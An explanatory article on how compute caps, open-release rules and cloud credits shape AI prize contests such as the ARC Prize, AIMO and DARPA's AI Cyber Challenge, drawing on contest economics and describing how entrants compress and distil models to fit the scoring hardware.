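# Compute limits, open-release rules and cloud credits in AI prize contests: who wins, and what carries over to safety prizes

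## What are these contest rules, and which AI prizes use them?

In an AI prize contest, a sponsor sets a task, scores the systems that entrants submit, and pays the entrants whose systems score best. The organiser must also decide how much computing an entry may use, whether winners must publish their work, and what computing the organiser will provide. Three large contests in the 2020s have made these decisions differently: the ARC Prize, for programs that solve visual puzzles; the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, for programs that answer olympiad mathematics problems; and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), for programs that find and repair flaws in software, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025.

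All of these contests are capability prizes, which reward making AI systems able to do more. AIxCC had a defensive purpose, but it also paid for new abilities. A safety prize pays for making AI systems safer or finding how they are unsafe, and its sponsor has to make the same choices about computing and publication.

### How a contest runs

Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, hosts both the ARC Prize and the AIMO Prize, which follow much the same procedure. An entrant uploads a program, usually with an AI model inside it. Kaggle runs the program on its own machines, without internet access, against a hidden test set of tasks that entrants never see, then posts the score on a public leaderboard. Entrants keep improving and resubmitting their programs until the deadline. The team that won the second AIMO contest submitted a model every evening and waited five hours for its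 score on 50 problems, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*.

The test set has to stay hidden because a model that has already seen the questions may have memorized the answers. Even then, each posted score reveals a little about the hidden tasks, and someone who submits often enough can tune a program to them. Contests usually address this by keeping two sets. In its 2025 contest, ARC Prize calculated running scores on a "semi-private" set and used a separate private set once, after the deadline, to determine the final ranking. AIMO also ranks its winners on a private leaderboard.

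Sponsors award part of the prize money by rank, to the top few entrants, largely regardless of score. The rest is for anyone who passes a fixed mark, and if nobody does, the sponsor usually carries it over to the next year. AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize* says the first AIMO contest set aside $253,952 for up to five top teams. The remainder of the $1.048 million pool, about three quarters of it, was for the first team to solve at least 47 of 50 problems on both the public and the private leaderboard. In a July 2026 talk, *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, Nakago (2026) said the reward for reaching 47 had grown to about $1.5 million by the third contest, and that nobody reached that score.

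### The compute cap

Training compute is the computing an entrant uses to build or adapt a model before submitting it. Evaluation compute is the computing the submitted system uses while the organiser scores it. A compute cap limits only evaluation compute, by fixing the hardware, the running time or the money spent. An entrant can still train for months on a rented cluster, as long as the finished system runs within the limit.

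Two entries to the third AIMO contest started from the same model and ran under the same compute limit, but used very different amounts of compute for training. Each had five hours on a single H100, a data-centre GPU (the kind of chip on which most large AI models run), to answer 50 problems. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, used gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, and spent no compute on training. The program reserved fifteen minutes of the five hours for start-up and delays, which left an average of 342 seconds per problem. Nakago, who works at the Japanese company Sakana AI, was on a team that trained the same model further on 32 GPUs.

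Entrants may even use training compute to fit under the cap. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for the 2026 ARC Prize. To run it on the permitted hardware, Frieder removed parts of the model, stored much of the rest at only three bits per parameter, and trained the smaller model to make up for the loss.

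Organisers who want to compare entries by price use the cost per task, which is the price of a run's evaluation compute divided by the number of tasks in the run. The top entry in the 2025 ARC contest scored 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report.

The ban on internet access matters as much as the hardware limit, because companies offer their best models, such as GPT and Claude, only through their own servers, which a program on an offline Kaggle machine cannot reach. An entrant who wants a large model must therefore use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, as the base model for the entry. The developer of an open-weight model may still keep its training data and code secret. A model is fully open if these are public too. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize launched a contest that admits only fully open base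 models, from the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families (AIMO Prize, 2026).

### The open-release rule and supplied credits

Under an open-release rule, winners must publish some or all of their code, model weights, data and methods to be paid. The first AIMO contest required all four. ARC Prize requires entrants to release the code and methods they wrote, under a permissive licence. They must do so before they receive their official private scores, so they have to decide whether to disclose their work without knowing what prize it would win.

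Credits are prepaid use of cloud computing or a commercial model that the organiser or its partners give to entrants. For the AIxCC final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 in credits for their language models, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). ARC Prize directs entrants who need computing for development to its partner Lambda, a cloud company.

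Kaggle contests in effect give entrants free computing by running their entries on the scoring machine, though nobody calls this credits. The machine's four GPUs limit rich entrants but help poor ones. ARC Prize valued this allowance at about $50 per entry in 2025, and the contest received 15,154 entries. If every entry had used its full allowance, the computing would have been worth roughly $760,000, compared with $125,000 in guaranteed awards for top scores and papers. The true figure is lower because many entries must have stopped early or crashed.

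Contests can also supply compute without tightly limiting how much researchers use. The Fields Model Initiative, which works alongside AIMO, runs a contest for methods of determining whether a model solved a problem by robust reasoning or by relying on a spurious pattern. Its *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* offers up to 128 H200 GPUs, a newer type than the H100, to researchers who submit an acceptable one-page proposal, and more if the proposal justifies it.

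### The ARC Prize

Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, and the AI researcher François Chollet set up the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation around a family of puzzle benchmarks that Chollet began. The foundation's stated mission is to "accelerate progress toward open Artificial General Intelligence" (AI with the general ability of a human mind) by making the best solutions free to all researchers.

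The 2026 contest had $2 million in prizes across three tracks. In the ARC-AGI-2 track, the system is given a few pairs of coloured grids, and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. It gets two guesses, and a guess counts only if every cell is right. The ARC-AGI-3 track uses small video-game-like environments without instructions, where the system must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The third track awards prizes for papers.

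ARC Prize divided the $700,000 for its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* in a way that fits its mission: $275,000 for the eight highest scores, $150,000 for passing 85%, and $275,000 for the best written account of a solution, which judges marked on six criteria. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that 8,466 teams had entered the two Kaggle tracks when the results came out in December. The foundation paid out nearly $1 million, and a $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed.

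ARC Prize caps compute, has an open-release rule, and supplies the scoring hardware. It also keeps a separate leaderboard that includes commercial models and doesn't apply the contest's limits on compute and internet access. That leaderboard offers no prize money.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

XTX Markets, a London algorithmic trading firm and major donor to mathematics, created the $10 million AIMO Prize in 2023 to "spur the open development of AI models that can reason mathematically" (AIMO Prize, *About the Prize*). The goal is a publicly shared model that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students. A $5 million grand prize is reserved for the first model to perform at that standard in an approved competition.

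Smaller progress prizes lead up to the main AIMO prize. The first used problems below IMO difficulty, the second went up to the level of national olympiads, and the third up to the IMO itself. IMO contestants write proofs that experts grade, and under the AIMO design principles, AI should be tested the same way. In the third contest, however, each answer was only a whole number between 0 and 99,999. A computer can mark thousands of such answers at once, but a correct answer earns the same credit whether it came from sound reasoning, bad reasoning or luck. The June 2026 contest introduced expert grading of proofs, with six problems.

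The first AIMO contest drew 1,161 teams, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). More than 4,000 teams have since taken part in a single year, and the prizes on offer have risen to $2.2 million, according to the Fields Model Initiative. AIMO has a compute cap and a broad open-release rule, and it now also requires winning teams to write a report on how they trained their models.

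### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran AIxCC with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research, because hospitals, power plants and water systems depend on open-source software with many undiscovered flaws. The agencies wanted autonomous systems able "to secure the open-source software that underlies critical infrastructure". Each team built a program that searched unfamiliar code for flaws, demonstrated that they were real, and wrote patches for them, without human control during scoring.

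For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real software projects totalling 54 million lines of code. Together, the teams found 54 of the flaws and patched 43. The score rewarded fast, correct patches and accurate reports, so a system could not do well by submitting lots of guesses. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for finalists who then integrated their tools into software used in critical infrastructure.

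AIxCC gave each team a fixed budget instead of a fixed machine, and entries could call commercial models over the internet. DARPA put average spending at about $152 per task, about 760 times the ARC figure, though an AIxCC task involves searching a whole software project rather than solving a single puzzle. All seven finalists had to release their systems as open source. They released only the software around the language models, so a user who wants to run a system as the team did may still have to pay a lab for access to the model.

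Different aims probably explain much of the difference in rules. ARC Prize and AIMO want methods that any researcher can study and rerun, and they ensure this by requiring entries to run offline with downloadable models. DARPA wanted working tools for defenders soon, and excluding the strongest models would have made those tools worse.

| | ARC Prize 2026 | AIMO Prize | AIxCC final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
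| Compute cap | Four L4 GPUs for twelve hours (ARC-AGI-2); one RTX PRO 6000 for nine hours (ARC-AGI-3) | One H100 for five hours (third contest) | A fixed budget for each team |
| Commercial models during scoring | No | No | Yes |
| Open-release rule | Entrant's own code and methods, before the official private score | Code, method, data and model parameters (first contest) | All seven finalists' systems |
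| Computing supplied | Scoring hardware; partners' credits for development | Scoring hardware | $50,000 of model credits per team from each of three labs |
| Prize money | $2 million | $2.2 million in the latest yearly figure; $5 million grand prize | $8.5 million |

### Who enters, and what it means to win

Entrants are frontier labs, other large firms or outsiders. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Other large firms are big technology companies that enter contests but aren't frontier labs. The main example is the chip maker NVIDIA. Everyone else is an outsider, whether a lone researcher, a university team, a small company or a nonprofit.

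Some teams are hard to assign to a single class. Numina, the nonprofit that won the first AIMO contest, counts as an outsider, but its founders worked with two AI companies, Hugging Face and Mistral. XTX Markets calls NemoSkills, the winner of the second, an independent team that included NVIDIA researchers, whereas NVIDIA presents the win as its own. It makes more sense to count NemoSkills under NVIDIA, since its members could draw on the firm's expertise. Team Atlanta, which won AIxCC, brought together three universities and Samsung's research arm, so it falls into two classes. The other six finalists on ARPA-H's published list were university groups and specialist security or research companies.

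Winning one of these contests can mean collecting the prize money, which is the easiest meaning to check. Numina collected $131,072 and NemoSkills collected about $262,000.

Asking who won can also mean asking whose base model the entry ran on. Nitarach competed alone, but the entry's mathematical ability came almost entirely from OpenAI's training, and changing the prompts added no reliable improvement. Frieder built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Counting prize cheques therefore doesn't show when an outsider has won with a system whose most expensive component came from a large company.

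Finally, "who wins" can mean who gains from the published result, and these winners need not have entered the contest. Numina released its models and datasets for other researchers to build on. NVIDIA used the work from its AIMO win in its own Nemotron models, so it gained much more than its share of the prize. In the AIxCC final, the teams' systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws. The volunteers and companies that maintain the affected software received reports of these flaws without entering the contest.

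## What does the theory of contests predict when strong and weak entrants compete?

Compute caps, open-release rules and cloud credits change either the cost of competing or the value of winning. Economists study such changes with contest models, in which every entrant pays for its effort but only the winner gets the prize. Effort can mean anything that improves an entry, including researchers' time, training compute and evaluation compute. Many of these models were developed to study lobbying, but the same math applies to research prizes.

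### The Tullock contest

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980 that a lobbyist's chance of winning a political favour depends on how much the lobbyist spends. In the simplest version of his model, an entrant's chance of winning is its share of total effort, as if each unit of effort were one lottery ticket. If two entrants put in x₁ and x₂ units, the first wins with probability x₁/(x₁+x₂).

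Suppose the prize is V, and a unit of effort costs side 1 c₁ and side 2 c₂. Side 1 then expects to gain V·x₁/(x₁+x₂) − c₁x₁. It keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds in expected prize money, which happens when V·x₂/(x₁+x₂)² = c₁. Side 2 stops when V·x₁/(x₁+x₂)² = c₂. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own effort, both equations hold. Solving them together gives three results:

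- side 1 wins with probability c₂/(c₁+c₂);
- side 1 puts in V·c₂/(c₁+c₂)² units of effort;
- the two sides together put in V/(c₁+c₂) units.

If a frontier lab and an outsider compete for a $1 million prize, the lab might pay $1 per unit of effort and the outsider $4, because it has less hardware and fewer staff. Each spends $160,000, which buys the lab 160,000 units of effort and the outsider 40,000, so the lab wins 80% of the time. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, a 2026 paper on contests made up of several battles, similarly shows that the two sides spend the same amount as each other in each battle. Its formula includes a number, r, that measures how strongly effort affects the outcome. In the simple model, r is 1. If r were ½, extra effort would bring smaller returns, and the lab would win only two-thirds of the time.

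The table shows how the outcome changes under different rules. Effort is in millions of units.

| | Lab's chance of winning | Total effort | Largest single effort | Lab's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap or credits | 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 | $0.64 million |
| Cap of 0.04 each | 50% | 0.08 | 0.04 | $0.46 million |
| Cap of 0.0625 each | 50% | 0.125 | 0.0625 | $0.44 million |
| Credits that cut the outsider's cost to $1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | $0.25 million |
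| Two outsiders, no lab | n/a | 0.125 | 0.0625 | n/a |

A cap of 0.04 million units makes the odds even by limiting the lab to the effort the outsider would make without a cap. It also limits the outsider, who would otherwise respond to the lab's lower effort by putting in 0.06 million units. The loosest cap that makes the odds even is 0.0625 million units, and under it the outsider puts in over 50% more effort than without a cap. In this model, any cap that restrains the lab reduces total effort, because the outsider never adds as much as the lab cuts.

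Credits that cover $3 of the outsider's $4 unit cost also make the odds even, and they raise total effort to 0.50 million units. The credits cost the sponsor $750,000 on top of the prize. If the sponsor added that money to the prize instead, total effort would rise only to 0.35 million units and the lab would still win 80% of the time.

The credits raise total effort because they make each unit cheaper, not because they make the odds fairer. The formula for total effort depends only on the sum of the two costs, so two entrants that each paid $2.50 per unit would have even odds but would still put in only 0.20 million units between them.

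The example assumes a discount on every unit, whereas AIxCC gave each team a fixed amount of model credits. In the model, a fixed gift worth $160,000 or less replaces money the outsider would have spent anyway and doesn't change its effort. For a gift to bring the outsider up to 0.25 million units, the sponsor would have to pay for all of them, which would cost $1 million. A small gift can still help an outsider that can't raise $160,000, a case the basic model leaves out.

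### When publication has a price

The lab expects to gain $640,000 from entering, so it does better to stay out if an open-release rule would make it publish methods whose release would cost it more than that in lost advantage. A cap of 0.04 million units lowers the expected gain to $460,000, and credits for the outsider lower it to $250,000. A sponsor who combines an open-release rule with help for outsiders is therefore more likely to lose the lab. If a second outsider takes the lab's place, total effort falls from 0.20 to 0.125 million units.

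If only the winner has to publish, however, the lab can subtract the cost of publishing from the prize and compete for what is left. If publishing would cost it $750,000, winning a $1 million prize is worth $250,000 to the lab, and it is evenly matched with an outsider whose costs are four times as high. It still expects to gain $62,500, so it enters, but it puts in much less effort. ARC Prize's rule, which requires release before the official score, works more like a charge for competing, while the first AIMO contest required only winners to publish.

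The lab's absence reduces total effort less when there are more outsiders. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026), which combines contest theory with language models to study platforms running several contests, gives the formula for any number of unequal entrants. With the lab and ten outsiders whose effort costs $4 per unit, total effort is 0.244 million units. Without the lab, it is 0.225 million. However many of these outsiders enter, the lab's chance of winning never falls below 75%. Some potential entrants would put in no effort at all. Against the original lab and outsider, this would be true of a third entrant whose effort cost more than $5 per unit.

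### If the highest effort always wins

Economists call a contest that the highest effort always wins an all-pay auction, because losers can't recover their effort, just as losing bidders in such an auction still pay their bids. With two entrants, no fixed pair of efforts is stable, since each entrant would want either to try slightly harder than the other or to save its effort, so both randomise how much effort they make.

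Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) analyzes a contest between two bidders who value a prize differently. Its formulas also cover unequal costs if we divide the prize by each bidder's cost per unit of effort, which gives the most effort that bidder would make. This maximum is 1 million units for the lab and 0.25 million for the outsider. Without a cap, the outsider makes no effort 75% of the time, the lab wins 87.5% of the time, and total effort averages about 0.156 million units.

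A cap can raise that total. With a cap of 0.12 million units, the outsider can match the lab's highest permitted bid, and an even chance of winning the prize makes that bid worthwhile. Both then bid the full amount, for a total of 0.24 million. In the Tullock contest, the same cap would reduce total effort from 0.20 to about 0.17 million. The results differ because the lab in an uncapped all-pay auction can deter the outsider and then win with a low bid, which the cap prevents.

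The cap raises total effort only within a fairly narrow range, which in the example is between about 0.078 and 0.125 million units. A looser cap leaves the average total and the odds unchanged, and a tighter one reduces effort. With a cap of 0.04 million each, the total is 0.08 million, the same as in the Tullock contest. Che and Gale also found that with more than two bidders, a cap can draw in some who would otherwise bid nothing. They suggested that limits on each firm's research spending could increase the total and bring an innovation sooner.

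Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein objected in a comment, also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, that real limits on lobbying are rarely so firm. In their model a bidder can exceed the cap at some risk of punishment, so the cost of bidding rises continuously. Che and Gale (2006) explained in their reply that such a cap has no effect. The objection applies less to a limit on evaluation compute, since a program can't use more GPUs than the scoring machine has. But a compute cap limits only one kind of effort, and an entrant can substitute another, as Frieder did with training compute. Neither model of a capped contest includes such substitution.

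The sponsor also must choose the cap before it knows much about the entrants. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that a lower cap may increase spending in a particular case but always reduces the total expected in advance. A sponsor who can't estimate what labs and outsiders would spend shouldn't count on setting the cap within the useful range.

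Excluding the strongest bidder can also raise total effort. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, showed that a politician who wants the most money from lobbyists may gain by shutting out those who value the prize most. Suppose a second outsider in the example has almost the same costs as the first. If the lab competes, the two sides that bid together put in about 0.156 million units on average. If it is excluded, the two outsiders are close rivals and together put in about 0.25 million. So an open-release rule that drove away the lab would increase effort in the all-pay auction but reduce it in the Tullock contest.

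The Tullock model is probably a safer guide to AI contests than the all-pay auction, and it gives sponsors no reason to expect more effort from a cap or from the lab's absence. A leaderboard looks like an all-pay auction because the highest score wins, but effort doesn't determine the score exactly. If an entry has an 85% chance of solving each of 50 independent problems, its score will vary with a standard deviation of about 2.5 problems, enough to reorder close rivals. Research ideas also fail unpredictably. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, a 1994 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, points out that the formula behind the exclusion result assumes the bidders' valuations are common knowledge. An outsider on Kaggle has little idea what a lab would be willing to spend.

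### Do strong rivals discourage weak ones?

The usual argument for levelling a contest is that in an uneven one the weak side gives up and the strong side then relaxes, which economists call the discouragement effect. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023) surveyed the evidence in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* and found it mixed. Professional golfers did worse on average when Tiger Woods was playing, and in tennis, growing inequality between opponents affected underdogs more than favourites. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) used results from darts and found that a skill gap lowered the weaker player's performance but raised the stronger player's. One explanation it offers is that strong players don't anticipate how much their opponents will slacken.

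Laboratory experiments suggest that the effect of inequality depends on its source. In one by Fallucchi and co-authors, described by Chowdhury and colleagues, two people with unequal abilities, budgets or valuations of the prize competed in a lottery-style contest. Weaker players worked harder than in an equal contest when the difference was in ability, and less hard when it was in budgets or valuations. Stronger players behaved much the same throughout. An earlier experiment by Hart and co-authors also found that unequal budgets reduced total effort, while unequal valuations had no statistically clear effect.

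This is weak evidence about AI contests, since people playing for small sums aren't choosing whether to rent a cluster. But it fits the case for credits better than the case for a cap. Outsiders are short of computing power largely because they are short of money. Credits ease that shortage directly, while a cap improves an outsider's odds without giving it more computing power.

### How many entrants should a sponsor want?

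In much of the theory, sponsors do better by limiting entry, although organisers of AI contests generally welcome as many teams as possible. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, modelled a research tournament in which the sponsor offers a fixed prize for the best innovation. The sponsor can't simply write a contract for the research because it can't observe the researchers' inputs or prove in court how good their results are. Taylor concluded that entry shouldn't be free, because each researcher works less as the number of contestants grows. Fullerton and McAfee (1999) put the ideal number at two, according to Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*. A smaller field also costs less to judge.

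The opposing argument is that more entrants try more approaches, and a sponsor needs only one of them to work. Boudreau and colleagues tested both arguments using contests from 2001 to 2007 in the elite division of TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to write algorithms. TopCoder divided several hundred programmers at a time into "rooms" of up to 20, gave every room the same three problems, and allowed 75 minutes. Software tested the solutions and awarded more points for faster correct answers. When TopCoder offered cash prizes, they depended on a programmer's rank within the room.

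The design let the researchers compare groups of different sizes working on the same problem. Nearly all rooms had 15 to 20 people, and the number varied largely by accident, because some registrants didn't turn up and the total rarely divided evenly among rooms. From 2004, TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random. The study covered 645 problems and 9,661 combinations of room and problem, and it adjusted for the skill of the people in each room.

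Each additional rival lowered the average score of the programmers in a room by 4.63 points, from a typical level of about 283. The best score in the room fell by only 0.88 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

The effect of extra rivals on the best solution depended on the type of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single category, such as sorting or geometry, and had a fairly standard solution method. The others combined categories, so it was harder to tell which approach would work. For example, 338 people opened a combined problem on basketball strategy, and only 47 solved it. For single-category problems, each extra rival lowered the top score by 5.46 points. For combined problems, the estimates imply a rise of about 2.2 points, though the average score still fell.

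This is a stronger argument for open entry in contests such as ARC-AGI-3, where nobody knows which method will work, than in contests where entrants mainly tune the same model. The numbers don't carry over directly, though. The effect of going from 15 to 20 people in a room is weak evidence of the effect of going from 100 teams to several thousand. Also, a programmer in a 75-minute contest can vary only how hard they think, whereas an AI team can also decide how much computing to buy.

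Contestants also respond differently to competition depending on their skill. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, studied 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests with random assignment. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. One explanation, from *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, is that a larger field raises the top rival score a strong contestant should expect, so it may have to work harder to win. A large number of outside entrants could therefore push a lab to do more, provided the lab enters.

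### Goals beyond total effort

Most of these results assume that the sponsor wants to maximize total effort. That suits a sales manager who wants the most sales from the whole team, but a research sponsor often cares more about the best entry. In the Tullock example with ten outsiders, removing the lab reduces total effort by only 8%, but the largest single effort drops from 0.184 million to 0.0225 million units. If a result requires one team to use a lot of computing, ten small efforts may not replace one large one.

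Other sponsors want a public good, such as published methods that anyone can use. The lab's effort has little value to them if the lab keeps its work secret, so they may prefer 0.125 million units of published work to 0.20 million units that stay mostly private. They should also discount duplicated effort, because twenty teams that make the same adjustment to the same open-weight model all add to total effort but contribute only one finding to public knowledge.

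Entrants also want more than the prize money. Only about a third of TopCoder's algorithm contests offered cash, and Boudreau and colleagues found that entrants responded to extra rivals in much the same way in the contests without it. TopCoder ratings helped people get jobs, and Google, Microsoft and other firms encouraged some applicants to obtain one. In a Tullock contest, such rewards add to the value of the prize. If the outsider in the example valued victory at $4 million, counting publicity and future work, while the lab valued it at $1 million, the two would be equally likely to win with no compute cap or cloud credits. A lab may also stay out if losing to an outsider would embarrass it.

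The basic models also assume that everyone chooses their effort once, at the same time, while Kaggle entrants can watch a public leaderboard for months. Chowdhury and colleagues review models of patent races, in which rivals invest repeatedly and can see who is ahead. In these models, effort rises as the gap narrows, but a large enough lead can make the follower drop out. A lab that posted a very high score early might therefore discourage outsiders more than the basic models predict.

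## How does a compute cap work, and what decides the score beneath it?

The ARC and AIMO contests cap compute by fixing the machine and the running time. ARC-AGI-2 entries get twelve hours on four L4 GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory each. ARC-AGI-3 entries get nine hours on one RTX PRO 6000, a more powerful chip that ARC Prize reserves for that track. AIMO allowed five hours in both its second and third contests, but moved from four L4s to a single H100. The ARC Prize page for ARC-AGI-2 mentions only "the Kaggle efficiency limits", so the exact figures for 2026 come from two entrants' papers, one by Frieder and the other by Nguyen and Trinh (2026), *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*.

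Dividing the machine time by the number of tasks in a run gives the computing available for each task.

| Contest | Machine | Time | Tasks per run | Computing per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Four L4s | 12 hours | 240 | 0.2 L4-hours |
| AIMO, second contest | Four L4s | 5 hours | 50 | 0.4 L4-hours |
| AIMO, third contest | One H100 | 5 hours | 50 | 0.1 H100-hours |

One twelve-hour ARC run covers 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones, so each task gets an average of three minutes on the whole machine. By Nguyen and Trinh's calculation, a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters produced about 490 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or 21 million in a run. Some tasks have more than one test grid, so a run includes about 340 grids. That left roughly 62,000 tokens per grid, enough for one long attempt but not two.

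AIMO presents problems one at a time and in random order, so a program has to decide how long to spend on each without knowing what comes next. NemoSkills, NVIDIA's team in the second contest, allowed 350 seconds per problem and saved any unused time. A later problem could use up to 210 extra seconds of that saved time, as Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues describe in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025). Nitarach's program in the third contest divided the remaining time equally among the remaining problems.

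### What a capped run costs

The 2025 ARC contest allowed about $50 of compute per run, or about $0.21 for each of the 240 tasks. The organisers reported a cost of $0.20 per task for that year's top entry, which is nearly the full allowance, so the figure isn't evidence that the winners were unusually thrifty.

Dividing the same $50 by only the 120 private tasks gives $0.42, so both figures describe the same limit. The *ARC Prize 2025* rules also required a grand prize winner to score 85% at an efficiency of about $2.50 per task. Spending that much on 240 tasks would cost $600, twelve times the value of a run. No program on Kaggle's machine could have come near that amount, so the hardware set the effective limit.

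A compute cap stops entrants from raising their scores by spending far more, as people can outside the contest. The company Poetiq wrote software that makes a commercial model repeatedly check and revise its answers. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31 per task, according to the organisers' *ARC Prize 2025* report. At the higher price, a run of 240 tasks would cost $7,440.

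The cap also makes entrants use their time better. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the 27-billion-parameter model without the twelve-hour limit, and it scored 42.4% at $0.45 per task, about twice what the cap allows. Nguyen and Trinh began at 26.8% under the cap and reached 44.0%. They trained the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, but most of the gain came from changes to how their program ran. The program cut off overlong reasoning, because answers the model had to give when it ran out of tokens were rarely right. It also started a long first attempt at every grid before trying any grid a second time. After each answer, the model wrote a short Python program for the puzzle's rule, and the system checked that program against the worked examples.

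### What the cap leaves free

A compute cap does not limit training compute, the data an entrant prepares, the size of the team, or the money another company spent training the base model. NVIDIA's two winning entries relied heavily on this freedom.

NemoSkills trained a 14-billion-parameter model by Alibaba to solve olympiad mathematics problems. The team collected 620,000 discussions from the web forum Art of Problem Solving and used a language model to extract the problems, discard unusable ones, and remove any that closely resembled questions in well-known tests. That left 540,000. The team then used two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to generate up to 32 solutions to each problem. It discarded solutions with wrong answers, which left 3.2 million, and trained the contest entry on 2.2 million of the DeepSeek-R1 solutions.

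DeepSeek-R1 is far too large to run on four L4s, but training a small model on its output (distillation) gets some of its ability onto the permitted machine. If those 2.2 million solutions averaged 5,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1 generated 11 billion tokens for them, not counting the solutions the team rejected. That is about a thousand times the roughly 10 million tokens the finished entry could generate in its five hours under the cap.

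Staff time doesn't count either. The seven members of NemoSkills included specialists in training, distillation and making models run faster, according to NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's entry to the 2025 ARC contest, NVARC, followed a similar plan with a model of at most 4 billion parameters. The team generated synthetic puzzles and trained the model on 3.26 million samples made from them and from existing puzzle collections. During scoring, the program trained the model again on each hidden puzzle's worked examples before attempting the puzzle. This second round counts against the cap because it runs on Kaggle's machine.

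Free training doesn't always raise the score. Nguyen and Trinh started with NVARC's released model, which averaged 29.0% on the semi-private tasks, and raised the average to 31.7% by training it further on 1,920 real puzzles. They also built 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules, with elaborate checks that each puzzle had only one plausible solution. No version of the model trained on synthetic puzzles did better than the one trained only on real ones. The synthetic grids were about twice as large as those in ARC's public test, and their answers had the same shape as the question much less often, which may be why they didn't help.

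The cap can also prevent a team from using what it has trained. NemoSkills trained its models to compare several solutions and choose the most promising, but this step was too slow for the contest. The team also had a much better model near the deadline but never got a high score with it. One reason may be that the newer model wrote about 10% more tokens per solution, which disrupted the program's time planning.

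### Fitting a large model onto the machine

Memory can rule out a model before speed matters. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that size, Frieder's 176-billion-parameter model would need 352 gigabytes, but the four L4s have only 96 in total. Nguyen and Trinh used the same base model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and put its size at 125 billion parameters, which would still need 250 gigabytes.

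Frieder first removed parts of the model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a "mixture of experts" model. Each layer contains 512 small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model uses about 6 billion parameters per token, so it is fast for its size, but the machine must hold all the experts in memory because the router may select any of them. Removing the least useful experts saves memory.

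To choose which experts to remove, Nguyen and Trinh first ranked them by how strongly each one affected the output when the router used it, and kept 384 in each layer. They then cut the number to 296, using records of which experts the model needed for ARC training puzzles. Choosing by frequency of use alone made the model less accurate, and they rejected 16 other expert lists and versions of the model. They used the saved memory for the model's record of the text it is working on. This, along with storing part of that record more compactly, raised the record's capacity from 0.55 million to 1.96 million tokens, so the machine could work on more attempts at once.

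The second step is quantization, which rounds each parameter so that it takes fewer bits. Frieder used three bits, which can distinguish only eight values, so the rounding is severe. Even without pruning, 176 billion parameters at three bits each would take about 66 gigabytes, which would fit on the four L4s.

Rounding this coarsely damages a model. The third step, quantization-aware distillation, repairs some of the damage by training the compressed model to reproduce the original model's output. Training applies the same rounding that will be used when the model runs, so the model learns parameters that still work after rounding.

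Moshkov and colleagues measured how much a model's format affects its accuracy. They ran the NemoSkills model in several formats on four L4s and tested it on two years of the AIME, an American school mathematics exam.

| Storage format | Tokens per second | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 210 | 82.7% | 66.7% |
| 8-bit integer | 315 | 82.7% | 66.7% |
| 4-bit integer | 436 | 72.7% | 60.7% |
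| 8-bit floating point | 310 | 83.3% | 68.7% |
| 8-bit floating point with drafting | 554 | 81.3% | 71.3% |

Using eight bits did not measurably lower the scores, since each exam has only 30 problems and a difference of two points is less than one problem. Using four bits lowered the score on the 2024 exam by ten points. The last row adds speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. NemoSkills trained a drafter that proposed three tokens at a time, and the large model accepted all three in about 65% of steps.

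Frieder trained a drafter too, and moved part of the model's record of earlier text from the GPUs to the computer's ordinary memory. Another change let the model continue after using a tool without rereading all the earlier text. These changes matter because a model that fits in memory may still be too slow. ARC Prize published a template that runs gpt-oss-120b on the ARC-AGI-3 machine, but warned that the model runs slowly there and that entrants shouldn't use it for every decision.

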